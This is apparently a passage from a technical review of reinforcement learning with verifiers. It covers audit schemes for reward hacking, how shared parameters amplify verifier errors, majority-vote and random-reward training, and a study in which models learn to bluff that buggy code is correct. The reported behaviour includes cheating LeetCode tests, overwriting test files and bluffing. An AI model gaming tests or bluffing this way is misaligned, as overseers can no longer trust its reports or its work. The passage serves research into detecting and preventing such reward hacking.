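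*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested a simpler use of reliable checks, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps turned most plateaus into delays. Preventing the collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. At that point the faulty verifier accepted every answer, so the model learned only from the perfect verifier.

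Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study which responses to audit in GRPO when auditing all of them is impractical, and what reward a caught error should receive. In a group of 16 responses with four accepted errors and 12 rejected responses, the errors have advantages of 0.75 and the others −0.25, before dividing by the standard deviation. If an audit catches all four errors and changes their rewards to 0, every advantage becomes zero, so training makes the errors neither more nor less likely. Changing their rewards to −1 instead reverses the advantages, and training then makes the errors less likely. An accepted error has its largest advantage when few other responses in its group were accepted, so the method audits the groups with the fewest acceptances first.

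They tested it on LeetCode programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was already cheating the tests in about a quarter of its responses. With a budget of one audit for every three accepted responses, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left the cheating rate at 36% to 52% late in training. It also used about twice as many audits, because the cheating responses kept passing the tests and adding to the budget.

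On a set of arithmetic puzzles, Li, Wang and colleagues compared their method with random audits that penalize each caught error more heavily to make up for the missed ones. Moya and colleagues' estimate of ∇f relies on similar weighting. The larger penalties also suppressed cheating, but accuracy on new puzzles ended 6.1 to 11.8 points lower, which Li, Wang and colleagues attribute to noise from a few very large corrections. Auditing every accepted response gave accuracy within about two points of their method's, but their method needed only 28% as many audits. Their analysis assumes that the audits are reliable. If the audits had systematic errors, the model could learn to exploit those as well.

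## How training on one question changes answers to others

The model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so acceptance on one question can fall while average acceptance p̄ rises. Whether a given response becomes more likely depends partly on which responses to other questions the verifier accepts, and on how many parameters affect both its probability and theirs.

### A sum over all questions

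Take a response o to a question x. Under gradient flow, its log-probability changes at the rate ∇log π(o | x) · ∇p̄. Since ∇p̄ is an average over the N training questions, this rate splits into one term per question:

d/dt log π(o | x) = (1/N) Σ Cov[R(o′), K(o, o′)]

The sum runs over every question x′, and o′ is a response sampled from the model for x′. The tangent kernel K(o, o′) is the dot product ∇log π(o | x) · ∇log π(o′ | x′). It measures how much a small step that makes o′ more likely also makes o more likely, and it is zero if the two responses depend on different parameters. The formula contains a covariance because ∇log π averages to zero, which is also why training can subtract a baseline. The covariance is positive when accepted responses to x′ have a larger kernel with o, on average, than rejected ones.

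In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues build on this decomposition, which they credit to earlier work on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The term with x′ = x is the effect of the question's own verdicts, including the drift toward common responses described earlier. The other terms exist only because the model uses the same parameters for every question.

For example, averaging 2 and 8 is the right method on the earlier speed question, but averaging on the tank question gives the wrong answer "5 hours". Suppose the model answers each question either by adding the rates or by averaging. On each question, its logit for averaging is the sum of a parameter shared by both questions and a parameter specific to that question. The verifier makes no errors, and p is 0.6 on the speed question. The table shows how fast the log-probability of "5 hours" changes on the tank question.

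| p on the tank question | Effect of the tank question | Effect of the speed question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | −0.060 | +0.035 | −0.025 |
| 0.05 | −0.002 | +0.006 | +0.004 |

At p = 0.29, training on the speed question cancels more than half of the effect of training on the tank question, but the wrong answer to the tank question still becomes less likely. At p = 0.05, the tank question has too few correct responses to produce a strong update, so the wrong answer becomes more likely even though the verifier always rejects it there. Average acceptance still rises, because acceptance rises more on the speed question than it falls on the tank question.

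### When many questions accept the same wrong answer

The same calculation applies to a wrong answer h that the model gives to many questions. Suppose first that the kernel links only identical answers. If the verifier accepts h on one question, training on that question raises the probability of h on every question, in proportion to the probability of h on that question times 1 − p. If the verifier rejects h, training lowers its probability everywhere, in proportion to that same probability times p. If p is 0.5 on every question and h is equally likely on all of them, h becomes more likely when the verifier accepts it on more than half of the questions. If p is 0.9, the verifier must accept h on more than 90% of them. Training can therefore amplify a shared error early on and suppress it later, as p rises.

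Li and colleagues tested this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters and 64 questions, each asking for the product of two digits from 2 to 9. Each answer is one of the 100 two-digit strings, so they could compute the probability of every answer at every step. For each question, the verifier accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong string. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the verifier's false positive rate at 1 in 99.

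Before reinforcement learning, the model answered correctly 44.1% of the time, and the error share averaged 12.8% over the questions. The table gives the average change in that share over ten runs.

| Training | Each question has its own wrong string | All 64 share one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam optimiser, step size 0.001 | −10.4 points | +2.8 points |
| Adam optimiser, step size 0.003 | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
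| GRPO, groups of 8 | −10.3 points | +66.3 points |

Unshared errors shrank because the verifier rejected the same string on the 63 other questions. At the smaller step size, accuracy reached 97.4% with unshared errors and 84.0% with one error shared by all questions. The 2.8-point increase in the first row isn't clear evidence of amplification, since the final error shares ranged from 2% to 56% and the median was below the starting value. At the larger step size, the shared error grew in all ten runs. At even larger step sizes, training amplified unshared errors too, and accuracy collapsed. At every step size where training converged, errors ended higher when more questions shared them.

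To check that shared parameters caused the dependence on the number of questions, Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the transformer. The dependence almost disappeared. When all 64 questions accepted the same string, the separate copies reduced the error share by 9.0 points and reached 95.9% accuracy.

The effect also depends on which questions the model tends to answer with the shared wrong string before this training. In another test, the starting model gave the string about the same probability on every question. Training then suppressed the string unless the verifier accepted it on all the questions, because the string had a substantial probability on each question where the verifier rejected it, and training there lowered that probability. In the main experiment, earlier training had taught the model to write the string mostly where the verifier would accept it, so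 the questions where the verifier would reject it had less effect.

A KL penalty can preserve errors that training would otherwise remove. When errors were unshared, a penalty of β = 0.3 kept the error share at its starting value and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The results also bear on which verifier errors to fix. Li and colleagues trained a model to make both kinds of error, then compared two repairs that each removed 64 accepted pairs of question and wrong answer. One repair removed the string shared by all questions, and the other removed the 64 unshared strings. Removing the shared string led to higher accuracy than removing the unshared ones, by 8 points at the smaller step size and 38 points at the larger one. There was also a 6-point gap when each question had separate parameters, so only the 38-point gap is strong evidence that sharing matters.

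This may explain why some models learned to overwrite test files, which works on every problem, while Zhang's did not learn to exploit gaps in the tests for single MBPP problems. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because they have not measured the overlap in a real language model. Zhang's accepted errors on MBPP also stayed constant, whereas the toy model's unshared errors declined.

### Learning from majority votes

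Shared parameters can also make wrong labels less harmful. In majority-vote training, the model answers a question several times, and its most common answer serves as the reference. This needs no stored answer, but it seems unable to correct mistakes. If the model usually gives the wrong answer "5 hours" to the tank question, training rewards that answer.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain the method's success by looking at whole batches. On one small Qwen model, a step along a question's own gradient changed its answers less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a batch of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. The single-question calculations in earlier sections therefore describe the tank question's contribution to an update, but not most of the change in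 its answers.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. To a first approximation, the batch update still raised the probability of the correct answer on 82% of them.

Whether wrong labels cancel depends on how similar their effects are. If B gradients have equal length s and an average pairwise cosine a, the length of their sum is

s × √(B(1 + (B − 1)a))

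If the average cosine between pairs of gradients, a, is 0, the sum of 256 gradients is 16 times as long as one gradient. If a is 0.022, the value Wilson and colleagues measured for correct labels on questions with a correct majority, the sum is 41 times as long. The errors from majority voting had an average cosine of at most 0.0004 at the start, no higher than random rewards would give. In large batches, the shared signal therefore grows much faster with batch size than the errors do.

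On five models, the estimated cosine between the expected update from majority votes and the expected update from reference answers was between 0.997 and 1.013, after correcting for the noise from sampling a limited number of questions. Values above 1 are estimation error.

To separate the effect of how many verdicts were wrong from the effect of which ones were wrong, Wilson and colleagues also flipped correct verdicts on one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They chose which to flip either at random or by a rule that rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones.

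| Verdicts flipped | Cosine with the correct update, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping verdicts only shortens the expected update, as the Youden index predicts. When the flips depend on response length, the model learns a length preference that applies to every question, so a larger batch can't average it out. On the same responses, majority voting gave the wrong reward 7.5% of the time and had a cosine of 0.997.

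Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which resembled the training questions. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After majority-vote training, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, so learning from other questions had corrected some mistakes.

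Training with reference answers still gave better results than majority-vote training. On all of MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 responses from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it to 77.2%. The gains in single-response accuracy were closer, at 26.2 points with reference answers and 23.7 with majority-vote training. Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap in voting accuracy. Errors from different steps had a small shared component (average cosine 0.03), so they accumulated slightly faster than random noise would. Agreement at each step therefore doesn't guarantee the same final model.

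In the study of wrong references that Gupta and Joshi describe, replacing a tenth of the references with the model's own mistakes did far less harm than replacing all of them. The batch view also helps explain this difference, because when every label is wrong, no correctly labelled questions remain to counteract the errors.

### Rewards that say nothing about correctness

Some models improve even when the rewards carry no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the verifier in several ways. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

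| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The base model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random chance, 50% for each response | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding boxed answers, or answers that match a chosen wrong one, can still favour useful habits. A wrong answer close to the right one may come from mostly correct reasoning, and the model must finish with a readable answer to match it. Gains from random rewards are harder to explain. Every covariance in the decomposition is zero, so the expected first update is zero on every question and the average gradient can't produce a gain.

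Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that could improve answers across many questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it had no way to run the code. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the model wrote code in about 90% of its responses or more. Forcing its responses to begin with a statement that it would use Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. Models from the Llama and OLMo families had no such useful behavior, and their accuracy mostly stayed flat or fell under spurious rewards.

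Researchers disagree about why random rewards would strengthen the habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which lets the probability of a token rise by a larger absolute amount if the token is already probable. Their runs with random rewards but no clipping did not reproduce the gain, although results varied widely between seeds.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on the clipping effect and conclude that it is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They find that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, but that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. In their account, random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. They also report gains for models outside the Qwen-Math family, including a Llama model.

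Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to this contamination. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The results of Shao and colleagues also fit this explanation. Rewards not based on the correct answer changed scores by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended.

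*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the network. But it treats every question that goes from wrong to right during training as leaked, so it would also count real improvement as memorisation.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains that contamination can't explain, because they tested on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in the next stage, which used more mathematics and other selected data. They trained both versions on the same two sets of stored responses, with the same random rewards. With one set, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier version 0.6. With the other, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. The difference must come from the models, because the responses and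 rewards were identical.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Training on meaningless questions can therefore change the answers to real ones, if the prompts share something relevant.

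The highest figures for random rewards come from the best of many runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the right answers. The average gains are much smaller and are better evidence of what these rewards do. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. A gain on Qwen models and old benchmarks doesn't show that a new reward identified correct answers.

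### When a gain must cost something elsewhere

Sometimes no update can raise average accuracy without lowering the success probability p on some question. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) derives the exact condition under which this happens for a model that chooses among a fixed set of solution strategies. The model uses strategy j with the same probability w(j) on every question, and the strategy solves question x with a fixed probability q(x, j). The success probability on question x is the sum of w(j) × q(x, j) over all strategies.

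The theorem says that a gain without a loss is impossible if and only if we can assign each question a positive weight y(x) such that every strategy has the same weighted total:

Σ y(x) q(x, j) = μ for every strategy j, where the sum runs over the questions

One direction is easy to prove. In the weighted sum of the changes in success across questions, each strategy contributes μ times its change in probability. These changes in probability add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The weighted sum is therefore zero, so if success on one question rises, success on another must fall.

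In the earlier example, adding the rates solves the tank question 90% of the time and averaging solves the speed question 60% of the time. With a weight of 2 on the tank question and 3 on the speed question, both strategies have a weighted total of 1.8. Moving 0.1 of probability from averaging to adding raises p by 0.09 on the tank question and lowers it by 0.06 on the speed question. The average p rises, but the weighted sum stays the same because 2 × 0.09 equals 3 × 0.06.

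The condition holds if each strategy can solve some question that no other strategy can. Liu's example shows that it can fail if each strategy is only the best on some question.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Question 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Question 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Moving 0.06 of probability from A and 0.04 from B to C leaves performance on question 1 unchanged and improves it on the other two. C is nearly as good as the specialists on their own questions, so it can replace them without a loss.

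A loss on one question doesn't always reduce average pass@k. Liu proves that the base model must overtake the trained one at large k if two conditions hold: each strategy is the only one that solves some question, and only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest questions. This would produce crossovers like those in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The conditions aren't necessary for a crossover. The tank and speed questions don't meet the second condition at the start of training, yet REINFORCE eventually raised their average pass@1 and lowered their average pass@16.

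Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of questions a model can solve, but the theorem supports this only under its assumptions that training cannot improve a strategy and that the policy cannot learn which strategy suits which question. A real model might learn to distinguish the tank question from the speed question and then improve on both. Liu also proves that under full gradient flow, performance doesn't fall on any question if each has its own parameters. The decline in the theorem therefore comes from questions sharing a limited set of strategies, and whether it occurs in a given language model is an empirical question.

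### When correct programs teach a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a case where one group of questions largely determines the answers to another. A model has to decide whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the function fails. A program checks that input, and the model earns a reward of r if the function does fail on it and nothing otherwise. If the model answers "correct", it earns a reward of b without any check, even when the function is buggy.

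Let a be the chance that the model finds a working counterexample when it tries. If the buggy programs were alone, honest attempts would earn more than bluffs when ar/b is above 1. But the training set also contains correct programs, where "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it there makes the same answer more likely on buggy programs. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest when

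ar/b > 1 + κ

where a now gives more weight to programs on which the model still gives both answers. The term κ is the push from the correct programs divided by the push from the buggy ones, multiplied by a coupling that Bottman and Oblomkov measured from gradients. It is an averaged version of the kernel terms between questions. As the model learns to call nearly all correct programs correct, their groups contain fewer mixed answers and κ falls.

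Before training, 1 + κ was about 2.1 for both code models, in units of the plain success rate. At a ratio ar/b of 1.25, the models should therefore become less honest at first and recover later. In the experiments, the share of buggy programs they identified fell nearly to zero before it began to climb. When one model was trained at the same ratio on buggy programs alone, it identified 92% of them after 10 steps, compared with 26% when the training set included correct programs. But by step 30 it called every correct program buggy, though it had judged 80% of them correctly before training. This was a single run, but it shows that training on either kind of program affects answers about the other.

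Training on buggy programs changes the models' answers about correct ones, and this also limits how much a higher reward for counterexamples can help. The measured couplings predicted that above a ratio of about 2.2, the models would start calling correct programs buggy. After 100 steps, they still judged 79% and 78% of correct programs correctly at a ratio of 2, but only 45% and 52% at a ratio of 3.

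Bottman and Oblomkov ran more tests on logic puzzles, where the model had to determine whether a statement followed from given rules. They compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, honest attempts were initially rewarded slightly less than bluffing. Honesty fell in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all the lottery runs ended in bluffing. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model's attempts improved until honesty received more reward than bluffing. The lottery's random rewards did not favor better attempts.

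Reinforcement learning changed the model's answers, but even after a collapse, its internal activations still contained information about the right ones. A linear classifier fitted to the activations before this training still gave a random derivable statement a higher score than a random underivable one at least 92% of the time.
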